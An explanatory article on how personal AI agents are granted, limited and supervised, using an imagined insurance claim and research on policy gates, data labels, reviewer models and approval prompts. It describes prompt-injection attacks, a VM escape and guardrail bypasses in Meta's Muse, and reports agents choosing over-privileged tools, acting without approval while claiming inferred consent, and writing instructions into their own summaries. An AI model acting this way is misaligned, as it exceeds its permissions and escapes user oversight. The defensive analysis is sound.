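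In one of Xu's examples, an app needs to read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. It can use either a BigQuery permission that allows 286 operations, 144 of which change something, or a read-only permission for Google's cloud services in general that allows 565 operations, 61 of which change something. The BigQuery permission is the better choice for a user who fears leaks, and the general one is better for a user who fears damage. In Microsoft Teams, an app can edit a channel message with a permission that allows 6 operations or one that allows 265, and the larger set does not include all 6 operations in the smaller one.

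The percentages show that a program can't always choose between permissions by counting, but not how often a user would face such a choice, because Xu built the tasks from the tables and did not observe what agents do. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the permission. The service could also add a permission that covers only what the competing permissions have in common.

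A similar choice could arise in Ana's mailbox if Gmail allowed permission by sender or by date. She could let her agent read all mail from the shop and the insurer, or all mail since she bought the laptop. Either would include what the agent needs, but mail from the shop would also reveal years of purchases, and recent mail would include her sister's messages about the divorce. Permission for the three messages alone would be narrower, but someone would have to know which three they are before granting it.

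### When the agent has to search first

Ana probably remembers the receipt and may have forgotten the refund. If she picks the messages herself, she may leave out the one about the refund, which reduces her claim. The agent would then ask for $900 without exceeding its permission.

The permission could instead be granted in two steps. The agent would first search the mailbox without being able to send anything or browse the web. Ana or a separate program would then finalize the list of messages, and a new session would receive those messages and the right to write to the insurer. Without a new session, an agent that had read a stranger's instructions during the search would still have them in its context when it gained the ability to send. The new session would also have to start without memories from the search. The insurer's reply will be a fourth message, not on the list, so the permission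 should also cover replies from that address.

An agent that asks for access in steps need not end up with much more than it would have requested at the start. Xu simulated 23,448 sequences of operations on Google services, using a program that chose the narrowest permission available at each step. The program ended with the smallest permission that covered the whole sequence in 98.8–99.5% of cases.

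Parkinson and colleagues propose a more general version, in which an agent would start with very little access and could borrow more within limits its owner set. Each loan would expire, and would cost more if the access were powerful or came close to a forbidden combination, such as reading private data and strangers' messages while being able to send. The agent would see these costs when planning its work. Parkinson and colleagues have not built or tested the system, so nobody knows whether agents would plan around such prices.

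### When the agent asks for too much

Limiting permission to a single task may not protect the user if an attacker can change the task. Zhu and colleagues describe an agent with read-only access that opens an email about a film night containing an instruction to delete the message after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope prompts the user to allow sending and deleting. The user has a chance to notice, but MiniScope's solver has correctly computed the smallest permission for a plan that an attacker influenced. Similarly, Noyan acknowledges that if an attacker can alter the task description, the model will grant the permissions that the altered description calls for.

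PAuth is harder to deceive because the permission comes from text that the user signed, and the servers' language models translate that text without any emails or web pages in their input. Deception becomes easier again when the agent fills in missing details. If a fake message gives Ana's agent a new address for claims, the agent may put that address in the request it asks her to sign. The address would be highlighted, but Ana would have to know that it was wrong.

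Agents also choose more powerful tools than they need when nobody deceives them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a test that gives an agent a task and six tools, three with limited powers and three with greater ones. Each tool is meant to be sufficient for the task, so the agent has no practical reason to choose a stronger one. Parkinson and colleagues report that 6 of the 11 models tested chose a stronger tool than necessary in more than 30% of cases across 544 scenarios.

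Telling agents how powerful their tools are makes them somewhat less likely to choose stronger tools than they need. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models and added each tool's privilege level to its description. This cut unnecessary use of strong tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. With an added instruction to use the least privilege, even the best configuration completed only 51.1% of scenarios without a risky tool, up from 18.8%.

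Xu's results look more encouraging, but the models only had to choose a grant, whereas the agents in ToolPrivBench were also trying to finish a job. Xu told six leading models to choose the grant with the least additional authority from a list, and in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions they picked one that could not be trimmed. For 22.1% of the choices, however, another option was no riskier on any of four measures and less risky on at least one. It is safer to let something other than the agent set the limits, and to enforce them with software that the agent can't override.

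### The cost in refused work

Tighter permissions also stop legitimate work. Before running his tests, Noyan decided that a system would be ready for use if it denied a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and if at least 90% of the permissions it granted were necessary (a precision of 0.90). No version met both conditions. The strictest setting of his small model reached a precision of 0.941 but denied a needed permission in 27% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, denied one in only 11% of tasks at its standard setting, but granted at least one unnecessary permission in 42%.

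Noyan estimated the effect of using a fixed list of approved cases, instead of the model's prediction, to decide when an agent may send email outside the company. The share of tasks that lost a needed permission fell from 21% to 18%, and precision also improved, from 0.915 to 0.940. Ana's permission uses the same kind of list, with one address on it.

Refusals under PAuth are milder, because the system asks the user instead of ending the task. Each of the 29 vaguely worded requests would have led to one or more questions for the user. Whether people answer such questions carefully is a separate problem, and they may stop reading them if the system asks too often.

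A refusal that nobody notices can be worse than one that stops the work. If an agent can't send a letter, Ana will find out when the insurer hears nothing, but if it can't read the refund notice, it may conclude that there was no refund. An agent with narrow access should therefore tell the user which searches it could not make.

### What a user can do today

Mail and file services support only parts of Ana's permission. Drive can limit an app to chosen files if the app's developer requests drive.file. Google Calendar has a scope that shows when a user is busy without showing the events. None of the mail scopes in the table can limit an app to three messages or one recipient.

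A technical standard called Rich Authorization Requests already lets an app include specific details, such as an amount and a payee, when it asks for permission. Services would have to change their systems to support it while keeping older apps working, which Li and colleagues consider difficult in practice. Sharma and colleagues add that the app would still need a separate permission for each call, and that the details have to be known in advance.

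The research systems differ in how much cooperation they require from others. MiniScope works with existing scopes, so an agent's maker could adopt it alone. OAuthHub requires app developers to add a new login option and users to install a program. PAuth requires either the bank or mail service to take part, or a trusted intermediary to hold the user's access tokens and check each call on the service's behalf. If an intermediary does this, the user's protection depends on the intermediary's security.

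Ana can partly limit the agent's access herself. A participant in Li and colleagues' survey said they would let Uber see a separate folder of travel emails, but not the whole mailbox. Gmail's scopes can't restrict an agent to one folder, but they do restrict it to one account. Ana could open a new email account, forward the three messages and the PDF to it, and connect the agent only to that account. She would have to find the refund notice herself and remember to disconnect the agent when the claim was over. The agent could still write to anyone, and her insurer would receive a claim from an unfamiliar address.

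## What keeps the limits in force when the agent errs or is deceived?

Ana could write her limits into the conversation: "Write only to the insurer, and ask me before you send anything." The agent's model would usually comply. But her instruction is in the same stream of text as her emails and the agent's own notes, and Gmail does not enforce it. Summer Yue's instruction to wait was also written into the conversation, and compaction probably removed it. Compaction summaries can also introduce instructions that no user gave. Willison discusses a report in which OpenAI found some models in training inserting instructions for themselves into their own summaries.

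A policy gate is a check outside the model that allows an action, blocks it or refers it to the user. *The Agent Access Model*, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, explains that the gate's location matters because instructions alone can't enforce a limit. Telling an agent never to send data to third parties influences its behaviour, but text that the agent reads can lead it to ignore the instruction.

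Permissions are usually checked at the tool call. A language model can only produce text, so to send an email it writes a structured request that names a tool, such as send_email, and its arguments, such as the recipient and body. Ordinary software then carries out the request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and argues for a separate decision at each call, so that a token granted at the start does not authorise every later call. It treats prompt injection as a way around authorisation. A stranger who emails Ana has no right to her files, but her agent does, and instructions in the email can lead the agent to use that right on the stranger's behalf.

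Microsoft adds that the services behind the tools should check permission again on every call. If they rely on the agent's software to have checked already, a single connector that omits the check can let the agent exceed its limits.

A gate also helps when nobody is attacking. Microsoft describes an agent that had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images. It found a free online text-recognition service, uploaded the picture and read the result. The picture was a test image, but it could have contained a customer's data. Ana's agent might do the same with a scanned receipt. A gate that allows uploads only to approved addresses would block this regardless of the agent's reasons.

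To compare the main designs, suppose Ana asks her agent to file an insurance claim for the laptop using the receipt, any record of a refund, her policy and the repair shop's report. Someone posing as the shop has added a message to the repair thread saying that the agent must forward last year's tax return to an address before the shop can release its report. The agent has broad scopes for Gmail and Drive, so neither service would block this.

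### Fixed rules on each call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a gate out of rules about tool names and arguments. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and states the conditions. A set for Ana's claim might look like this:

| Tool | Allowed when |
|---|---|
| read_email | The sender is the shop, the repair shop or the insurer |
| read_file | The file is the policy PDF |
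| send_email | The recipient is the insurer's claims address |

Ordinary software checks every call against the rules. It applies the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that no rule matches. Even if the message in the repair thread completely deceives the agent into trying to open the tax return, the software will block the call because the agent may open only the insurance policy. It will also block an attempt to write to the stranger. By default, Progent returns an error with the reason and an instruction to try other tools or arguments, so the agent can continue with the claim. A rule can instead make the software end the session or ask the user.

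Few users would write such rules themselves. In Progent, a language model drafts the first set from the user's request and the list of tools, before it has seen any emails. The model then has to update the rules as the agent learns more. For example, Ana's request doesn't include the insurer's claims address, so the agent has to find it and the model has to add it to the rules. An attacker can exploit these updates because the model now reads text from outside.

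Progent therefore treats narrower rules differently from wider ones. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that the rules P allow. New rules P′ take effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that they allow nothing the old rules did not. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, checks this by looking for a call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would block. If the old rules allow email to the claims address and the new ones allow email to anyone at the insurer, then a message to its sales department is such a call. The update counts as an expansion and needs approval. The same happens if the fake repair message persuades the model to add the stranger's address. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only shrink.

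Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, with hostile instructions hidden in the results that the agent's tools return. The agent and the model that wrote the rules were both GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Rules drafted from the request and never changed | 2.5% |
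| Rules updated during the task, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

The first set of rules provides most of the protection. Updates improve security even when the system approves every expansion, because only 6% of the updates were expansions. The rest narrowed the rules or left them equally strict, for instance by fixing a recipient once the agent had found the right one. The 0% result depends on a reviewer who notices every inappropriate rule, and a user in a hurry may miss some.

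With Progent, the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without a defence. When other models ran the agent, Progent reduced task completion marginally at most. It also helped models that already resisted attacks well. With Claude Sonnet 4, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. On a second benchmark, ASB, successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Rules the researchers wrote by hand stopped these attacks too.

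An outside assessment, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), objects that Progent's guarantee is only as good as its rules, and that hostile text in a tool's output may cause an update to relax them. The solver prevents such relaxation only if someone competent decides on the expansions. It can't detect a mistake in the original rules, because it only compares new rules with old ones. If the first rules let Ana's agent write to anyone, every later set could pass the check and still allow the agent to send out the tax return.

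Browser use is a more practical problem for personal agents. Progent's rules work on text arguments, and Shi and colleagues say it cannot yet handle agents that click on screens. The gate can check an instruction to send an email to a particular address, but it can't check a click at a point on a page unless it also has information about what the button does. If Ana's insurer takes claims only through its website, the agent has to work there with her login. This would give the agent its widest powers in the place where rules of this kind protect her least.

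### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, deals with the fake repair message by making sure that the model that plans the work never reads it. One model sees only Ana's request and writes the plan as a short program:

1. Find the receipt and extract the price.
2. Find any refund and extract the amount.
3. Open the policy and extract the deductible.
4. Open the repair thread and extract the verdict.
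5. Calculate the claim, write the letter and send it to the insurer.

A second model, which has no tools, reads the documents and fills in the values. The hostile message in the repair thread may deceive it, but the model can then only return a bad answer to the question in step 4. For example, if it returns "forward the tax return" as the verdict, the program puts that sentence in the letter. The tax return stays in Drive because no step opens it.

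The program must also track where each value came from. Step 5 needs the insurer's address, and if the agent takes it from an email, a forged email could supply the wrong one. A stranger would then receive the claim even though every step ran as planned. CaMeL labels each value with its source and can block private data from being sent to an address that came from an untrusted source.

This approach works best when the user can say in advance what needs doing. It is poorly suited to an example from Shi and colleagues, in which a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email from Alice. The plan depends on the email, so a planner that cannot read it has little information to work with. Insurance claims start out predictable and become less so. If the insurer replies with a list of further documents, Ana's agent needs a new plan. Either Ana reads the list and makes a new request,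 or the insurer's text has to be allowed some influence over the planner.

Shi and colleagues add that CaMeL requires developers to change an agent's internal structure and reduces the number of tasks the agent completes. Progent needs only a check between the agent and its tools, so it is easier to add to an existing product.

### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, from researchers at Microsoft, puts the restriction on the information itself. Each item has one label for who may see it and another for whether its source is trustworthy. The labels pass to anything the agent makes from the item, so a summary of a secret document is also secret.

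Suppose Ana and the insurer may see the receipt, but only Ana may see the tax return. If the agent writes a letter that draws on both, the permitted readers are those that the two documents have in common:

{Ana, insurer} ∩ {Ana} = {Ana}

The gate would not let the agent send that letter to the insurer, let alone to the stranger. It would block the letter even if the agent had reworded the tax return or copied a single figure from it, because the label depends on the letter's sources, not its wording. A filter that searches outgoing mail for the words "tax return" would miss both cases.

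The trust label limits what untrusted text can influence. The repair thread is untrusted, so anything the agent decides after reading it is also untrusted, and the gate can block sensitive actions that depend on those decisions. Applied strictly, this rule would make the agent nearly useless, because after reading one email from a stranger it could do nothing important for the rest of the session. To avoid this, FIDES can keep untrusted text in a sealed variable, which the planning model passes between tools without reading it. The agent could then attach the repair report to the claim, but it couldn't use the report to decide whether to make the claim.

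Someone also has to assign the labels before the agent starts, which Shi and colleagues name as the design's main requirement. Ana won't label 40,000 messages, but she could mark everything in Drive as private to her and everything in her mailbox as untrusted, then release individual documents to the insurer as the claim requires. This is close to her task-scoped permission, which lists three messages and one PDF, except that the limit still applies after the agent has read them.

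Shi and colleagues left both CaMeL and FIDES out of their AgentDojo comparison, so Progent's 1.0% does not show that it is the safest of the three. The designs also protect against somewhat different things. Fixed rules can stop a call to the wrong address, but they don't trace where the contents of a permitted message came from, as labels do.

### A second model as reviewer

A developer can also have another model review what the agent is about to do. This requires no rules or labels, and the reviewer can handle situations that nobody foresaw. For example, a capable model would probably judge that forwarding a tax return to a repair shop is not part of claiming for a laptop.

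The reviewer's weakness is that its answer is another model's judgment, which the attacker may be able to influence. If the reviewer reads the repair thread for context, it also reads the explanation of why the shop needs the tax return. Cloudflare notes that a system's inference about the user's intent can inform a decision, but that an attacker can shape the inference through the text the system reads. A safer reviewer would receive only Ana's request and the proposed action. Progent takes a similar precaution by withholding tool results from the model that decides whether the rules need an update at all. But a reviewer with less context will also stop more legitimate actions. For example, an insurer may have a good reason for requesting an unexpected document, but the reason will be in the email that the reviewer can't read.

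Three of the defences that Shi and colleagues compared with Progent were models that scan tool-call results for injected instructions. All three did poorly on AgentDojo, with many false alarms and missed attacks, apparently because the attacks differed from those in their training data. None of the three reviewed the agent's actions. That is arguably easier, because whether an email fits the request is a narrower question than whether a text is meant to manipulate someone.

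Defences that do well against a fixed set of attacks generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them. This matters most for reviewers and detectors, because an attacker can keep rewording a message until the model accepts it. Rewording a message can't add an address to a fixed list, though an attacker can still try to get the user to approve one.

### How Muse combines them

Meta's Muse combines several of these ideas. According to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), Meta designed the system assuming that the agent may be under attack and will make mistakes regardless. This is the maker's own account, as Sheasha is a vice-president at Meta Superintelligence Labs.

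Meta divides each user's virtual machine into two parts. The agent works in the first, a closed-off area that Meta calls the runtime cell, which contains the agent's software, the user's working files and the programs the agent runs. The cell has its own file system and network connection, and full administrator rights inside it do not extend to the rest of the machine. The second part holds the more sensitive data and the security services. These services include separate models and classifiers that inspect the inputs and outputs of Muse's main model, partly to catch prompt injection. Meta put these models and classifiers outside the cell because the cell has to process untrusted material.

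Credentials stay outside the cell too. According to AI Central's *Zuckerberg's Persistent Assistant*, the model works only with stand-ins for the real passwords and access tokens. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a similar service that attaches credentials after a request has left the agent's isolated workspace, and Nous Research's *Egress proxy* describes one for another agent, Hermes.

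The impostor in the repair thread couldn't use a stand-in token, but he asked for the tax return, which the agent can fetch without seeing the real token. Another control has to limit what the agent does while it is connected.

Sentinel is responsible for enforcing the limits. It must approve every request that leaves the machine, and according to Sheasha, the agent can't override it. Punto Informatico's *Meta Muse* reports that Sentinel monitors access to the internet and to connectors, and that Muse asks the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Users can also limit the email connector to reading. Ana would then have to send the claim herself, but no message in her inbox could cause Muse to forward anything through the connector. If she allows sending and the classifiers miss the fake message, Muse will ask her whether to send the email, and whether the tax return is sent will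 depend on her answer.

Payments work on a similar principle. For each purchase the user approves, Stripe's payment service, Link, issues a virtual card number that works only once, so an attacker can't reuse a number that a shop leaks or that is stored in the agent's files. Gear Live (2026) adds that purchases come with cover for lost or damaged items. These protections don't help Muse judge whether a purchase is a good idea. If the impostor in the repair thread asked for an $80 inspection fee and Ana approved it, the payment would still go through.

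### What outsiders have checked

Outsiders have tested parts of this design, mostly by trying to break it. NebuSec's takeover of a virtual machine got past Sentinel, and the web page that imitated Muse's browsing tool also got past safeguards. eWEEK traces the $300,000 finding to an authentication check that trusted a marker added by Meta's own local software. After Meta changed the system's setup, requests from outside could carry the same marker. Because a gate is ordinary software, a change elsewhere in the system can open it even if nobody changes the rules.

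Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported that Meta also had to repair the isolation between users' virtual machines shortly before launch. According to UNN, a source at the company said that many leading engineers there consider a major data breach inevitable. This is one anonymous person's account of colleagues' opinions, but those colleagues know the system better than outside testers do.

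An agent may look for a way around a refusal even when no attacker is involved. AI Central cites a Reuters report that some Meta employees, testing Muse in ordinary use as late as launch week, saw it work around its guardrails and expose personal iCloud photos, and that monitoring had switched itself off without explanation. Developers want agents to persist, and *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta's newer models can try other approaches when they meet an obstacle. A rule about email is of little use if such an agent can paste the same document into a web form. The gate has to cover every route by which data can leave, which is a good reason to put one at the network connection, as Meta did.

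These reports show that particular safeguards failed and, in most cases, that Meta says it repaired them. They do not show how often Sentinel stops harmful requests or holds up legitimate ones, so they cannot be used to compare it with Progent's results on AgentDojo. Meta's offer of up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user should attract capable testers, but they will report individual flaws rather than measure these rates.

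Users also have to trust Meta. AI Central notes that company policy, not encryption, keeps Meta's employees out of a user's machine. Meta has announced a later version, the Confidential VM, that would encrypt the machine with a key only the user holds. Punto Informatico expects it by the end of the year. Meta has promised independent audits of that design but hasn't given a date for them.

### Harm within the permission

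Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the access a task needs. In their example, a seller manipulates an agent into preferring his product over other valid choices. Progent can't prevent this because choosing a product is part of the agent's task.

In Ana's case, instead of asking for the tax return, the impostor could write that the laptop needs only a $90 repair. Her agent has permission to read the thread and write to the insurer, so it passes the figure on, and the insurer offers $90 instead of $700. Fixed rules allow the message because the insurer is a permitted recipient, and CaMeL's plan runs as written. FIDES would mark the figure as untrusted, but it would do the same to an honest figure from the real shop, whose opinion the insurer has requested. A reviewing model would be checking a claim letter that quotes a repair estimate, which is what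 Ana requested.

The agent's own mistakes, such as overlooking the refund, get through in the same way. A rule could cap the claim at $700, but someone would have to do the calculation before writing that rule.

A series of permitted actions can also add up to something the user would have refused. Surapani and colleagues list limiting this accumulation among the field's main unsolved problems. The insurer might ask Ana's agent one reasonable question a week about when she was home, who else lives there and what else she owns. A gate that checks each email separately could allow all of them, and after two months the insurer would know far more than Ana would have told it in a single letter.

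The tax return could still reach the impostor without any forbidden tool call. Ana's agent only has to believe the message and tell her, "The repair shop needs last year's tax return before it can release its verdict. Please send it to this address." Progent does not check what an agent writes to its user, and labels would not stop the report either, because Ana is entitled to see everything in her own mailbox. Pogorelec notes that Meta recommends human confirmation before irreversible actions, but here Ana would send the document herself because her own agent had asked her to.

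## When should the agent ask, and how well do people answer?

Several of the safeguards described so far, including those in Muse, PAuth and Progent, can require the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. An approval request protects Ana only if she reads it before pressing "allow".

### When to ask and what to show

The earliest an agent can ask is when Ana connects her account, which is when Google's consent screen appears. An agent can also ask at first use, for example when it first needs to send an email. That question is easier to understand because Ana knows what she is trying to do, but if her answer covers all later emails, approving a harmless note to the shop also approves the claim letter. With per-action approval, the agent avoids this by asking before every email, but Ana has to answer many more questions. With per-task approval, Ana accepts a plan for the whole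 claim, and the agent asks again only if it needs to go beyond the plan.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and users could not approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking. The Claude chatbot let users mark a tool as "Needs approval", but it still created an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. Users mostly had to choose between constant questions and an automatic reviewer that they could barely see or control.

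The wording of a request matters too. "Send the claim to your insurer?" is quick to read, but it looks the same whether the claim is for $700 or $900. A fuller request would show the recipient's address, the amount, the text and the attachments. It would still show only what the agent is about to send, so Ana would have to remember the refund to notice that the letter omits it.

An experiment on AI agents suggests that the evidence should appear next to the question. *SEAM* (2026) asked agents that were about to submit a form whether the action should go ahead as it stood. Asking reduced harmful submissions by 5–12 percentage points. The reduction was 17–27 points when the warning sign was on the page in front of the agent, but asking changed almost nothing when the agent had read the warning several steps earlier in an email. People may not behave the same way, but Ana's job would also be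 easier if the refund notice appeared beside the letter.

In a long task, the agent can also ask too late. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared checkpoints during a task with a single confirmation at the end, and 39 of 48 participants preferred the checkpoints. Checkpoints saved the most time when the agent had made a mistake early on. A missed refund is that kind of mistake, because the calculation and the letter both depend on it.

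### How people decide what to share

Wu, Yang and colleagues published the most detailed study of data permissions for agents, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. Each participant answered 20 permission questions about tasks such as booking travel or handling taxes. For each piece of data, they chose whether to always share it, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it. A quarter of the questions included data that the task didn't need, and participants were warned that this could happen.

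Participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of the data in entertainment tasks, 32.2% in shopping and 22.2% in finance. They were more careful with sensitive data, but only 18.7% made the appropriate choice for at least 90% of the data types, and nobody did for all of them. The researchers defined "appropriate" as sharing the data they considered necessary for the task and withholding the rest, so someone who deliberately withheld a passport number they considered necessary was counted as wrong.

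Participants also shared data that the task didn't need. They shared it about 78% of the time when they believed it was needed, and still about 38% of the time when they recognised that it wasn't. The study began with questions about privacy, which tend to make people more cautious, so people may share even more in ordinary use.

Wu and colleagues then tried to predict the answers, so that an assistant could ask fewer questions. They gave a language model each user's earlier choices, along with details such as age range and attitude to privacy. A second program looked for people who had made similar choices, as shops do when recommending products. Together, the two programs predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly.

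The test used 7,563 firm decisions, of which 5,244 were "always" and the rest "never", so a program that approved everything would have been right 69% of the time. The predictor was right 66.9% of the time with no record of the user's earlier choices, and 77.7% of the time with answers from one to four earlier tasks. It also approved 15.2% of the sharing that users had ruled out.

It did better when it could leave difficult cases to the user. It was right 94.4% of the time on the 25.9% of decisions where it was most confident, but that left about three-quarters of decisions to the user. Its accuracy on payment details was only 59.1%, mostly because it refused to share data that the user would have shared.

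A correct prediction can also repeat a user's bad habit. If Ana usually shares more than a task needs, an assistant that learns from her will do the same, without asking the question that might have made her stop. The study did not cover actions such as sending a letter or spending money.

### Eighteen requests in a day

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who work outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and spending. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were part of the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass nobody had asked for.

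One group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. For a second group, a model approved eight actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. The third group first set rules for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. For each type of action, they could choose whether the agent was always allowed to do it, had to ask first, or was never allowed to do it.

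The table shows how often participants approved each of the seven excessive actions when the agent asked.

| Action nobody had requested | Asked about every action | A model chose what to ask | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
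| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The model in the second group made no errors, but participants approved 46% of the excessive actions it referred to them. The protection this kind of reviewer provides is therefore limited by how well users answer.

The users' own rules did worst, blocking 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% when people decided everything case by case. This was mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then tended to say yes. They approved 24 of 56 actions that, before the simulation, they had said the agent should never take. All three groups reported a high sense of control.

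There were only eighteen requests, so fatigue probably isn't the whole explanation. The actions looked helpful, and some arguably were, since many people would be glad to have an agent call the airport. No real money or messages were at stake. The last column also includes only people who had chosen "ask", so it isn't a clean comparison with the other two. Still, people approved many actions they had never asked for, even though each request named the data, recipient or amount involved.

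### Approval as a habit

Better evidence of fatigue comes from programming. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing and running software on a developer's computer. The company's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code at first asked before changing files, running commands or using the network, and that users became less attentive within weeks. Users accepted 93% of requests according to an earlier figure, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

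Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test this directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code on a coding task and replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, but that doesn't explain why refusals became less common later in the session.

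People seem to review plans more carefully than individual actions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. Users may reject a plan because they want something done differently rather than because they have spotted a danger, but they have at least read the plan if they ask for changes.

Limiting what an agent can access can reduce the number of questions it asks, even without a better reviewer. When Anthropic confined Claude Code to the user's project folder and blocked network access by default, it asked for permission 84% less often, because it could do less damage inside those limits. Ana's task-scoped permission would work similarly. If the agent can read only three messages, it doesn't have to ask before opening each one.

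### Letting a model answer

In Anthropic's auto mode, a second model decides most approvals. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. To guard against manipulation, it doesn't see the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask the user.

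In an early test, the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In the cases it missed, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully.

Few people seem to check that carefully. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the paid testers saw, while the testers blocked 13.6%. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and the testers stopped six that it had let through. Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product, and the test covered one kind of obvious danger. Two outside firms working with Anthropic also tested auto mode. Apollo Research's attacks got past it 12% of the time at first and 7% after improvements, while none of Trajectory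 Labs' 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded. Yan cites a separate stress test in which automatic review missed some overreach when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

These figures all come from coding and may not apply to mail or money. Ana can't take back a letter, whereas developers can often restore an earlier version of a file. It is also easier to see the danger in a command that deletes a database than to notice that a claim is for $900 rather than $700. But Ana may find an email easier to judge than a line of code. Anthropic doubts that people without technical training can assess the commands its agents run. In late October 2026 it began making automatic review the default in most Claude apps, but its published figures cover only Claude Code.

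### More questions or fewer?

People who want agents to ask for approval frequently argue that only the user knows what she wants. Auto mode's misses support this argument, since most of them happened because the reviewer misjudged what the user had agreed to. The answers that Wu and colleagues collected also support it, since participants disagreed so strongly about sharing bank details, travel plans and employment records that no single default would suit everyone.

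Critics of approval requests argue that knowing what you want doesn't help if you don't read the request. Constant requests also defeat the purpose of an agent, because a user who has to check 30 steps might as well do the job herself. Users can also ask for something harmful without realizing it. In a security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine work but contained an instruction to send out secret login keys. The employee ran it, and in 25 repeat runs Claude sent the keys 24 times. Asking the employee for approval would probably have achieved little, since the employee had just requested the work.

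Supporters of approval can argue that if users get tired, the agent should ask better questions rather than stop asking. Users do push back on plans, and Yan's participants stopped more excessive actions when they decided on each one than when they relied on their own rules. But unlike tired users, automatic review performed as well in long sessions as in short ones in the tests on coding.

The two sides are partly talking about different actions. Ana's agent doesn't need to ask before opening the policy she told it to read, and a model can make that judgment. But only she knows whether she is willing to tell the insurer that she left the dishwasher running while she was out. A question is worth her time when the answer depends on something only she knows, or when a mistake would be serious. The agent shouldn't ask about actions she would never want, because she might approve one anyway.

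### Which questions Ana should get

For the laptop claim, this could work as follows.

| Step | Can Ana undo it? | Cost of a mistake | Affects someone else? | What the agent should ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate the claim and save a draft | Yes | None until it is sent | No | Nothing |
| Search for the receipt, refund and insurer's email | No, but it changes nothing | Usually low | Yes, it may open family messages | One question for the task |
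| Read the policy PDF | No, but it changes nothing | Low | No | The same question |
| Ask the insurer for news, in fixed words | No | Low | Hardly | The same question |
| Send the claim | No | $200 if the refund is missing | Yes, the insurer and anyone named | Approval of the exact letter |
| Answer the insurer's questions or send another document | No | Possibly high | Possibly | Approval of the exact reply |
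| Pay an $80 inspection fee | Perhaps | $80 | Little | Approval of the payee and amount |
| Accept the insurer's offer | Often not | Up to $700 | No | Approval of the exact terms |
| Delete mail or send the tax return | No | High | Possibly | Nothing, because the gate blocks it |

The single question for the task might read: "Until 31 January, may I search your mail for the laptop's receipt, any refund and messages from your insurer, read your policy, and ask the insurer for an update up to once a week?" The request should also show the insurer's address and the wording of the weekly message. Even if the agent made 30 tool calls, Ana would only have to answer this question and approve the claim letter, unless the insurer wanted something more or money was involved.

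The three tests sometimes conflict. Searching Ana's mail takes little effort and changes nothing, but it may expose her sister's messages, so the agent needs Ana's agreement. The weekly message can't be recalled, but it gives the insurer no new information, and Ana has already seen the words. An $80 fee is small compared with the claim, but the agent should still ask if the payee's details came from an email.

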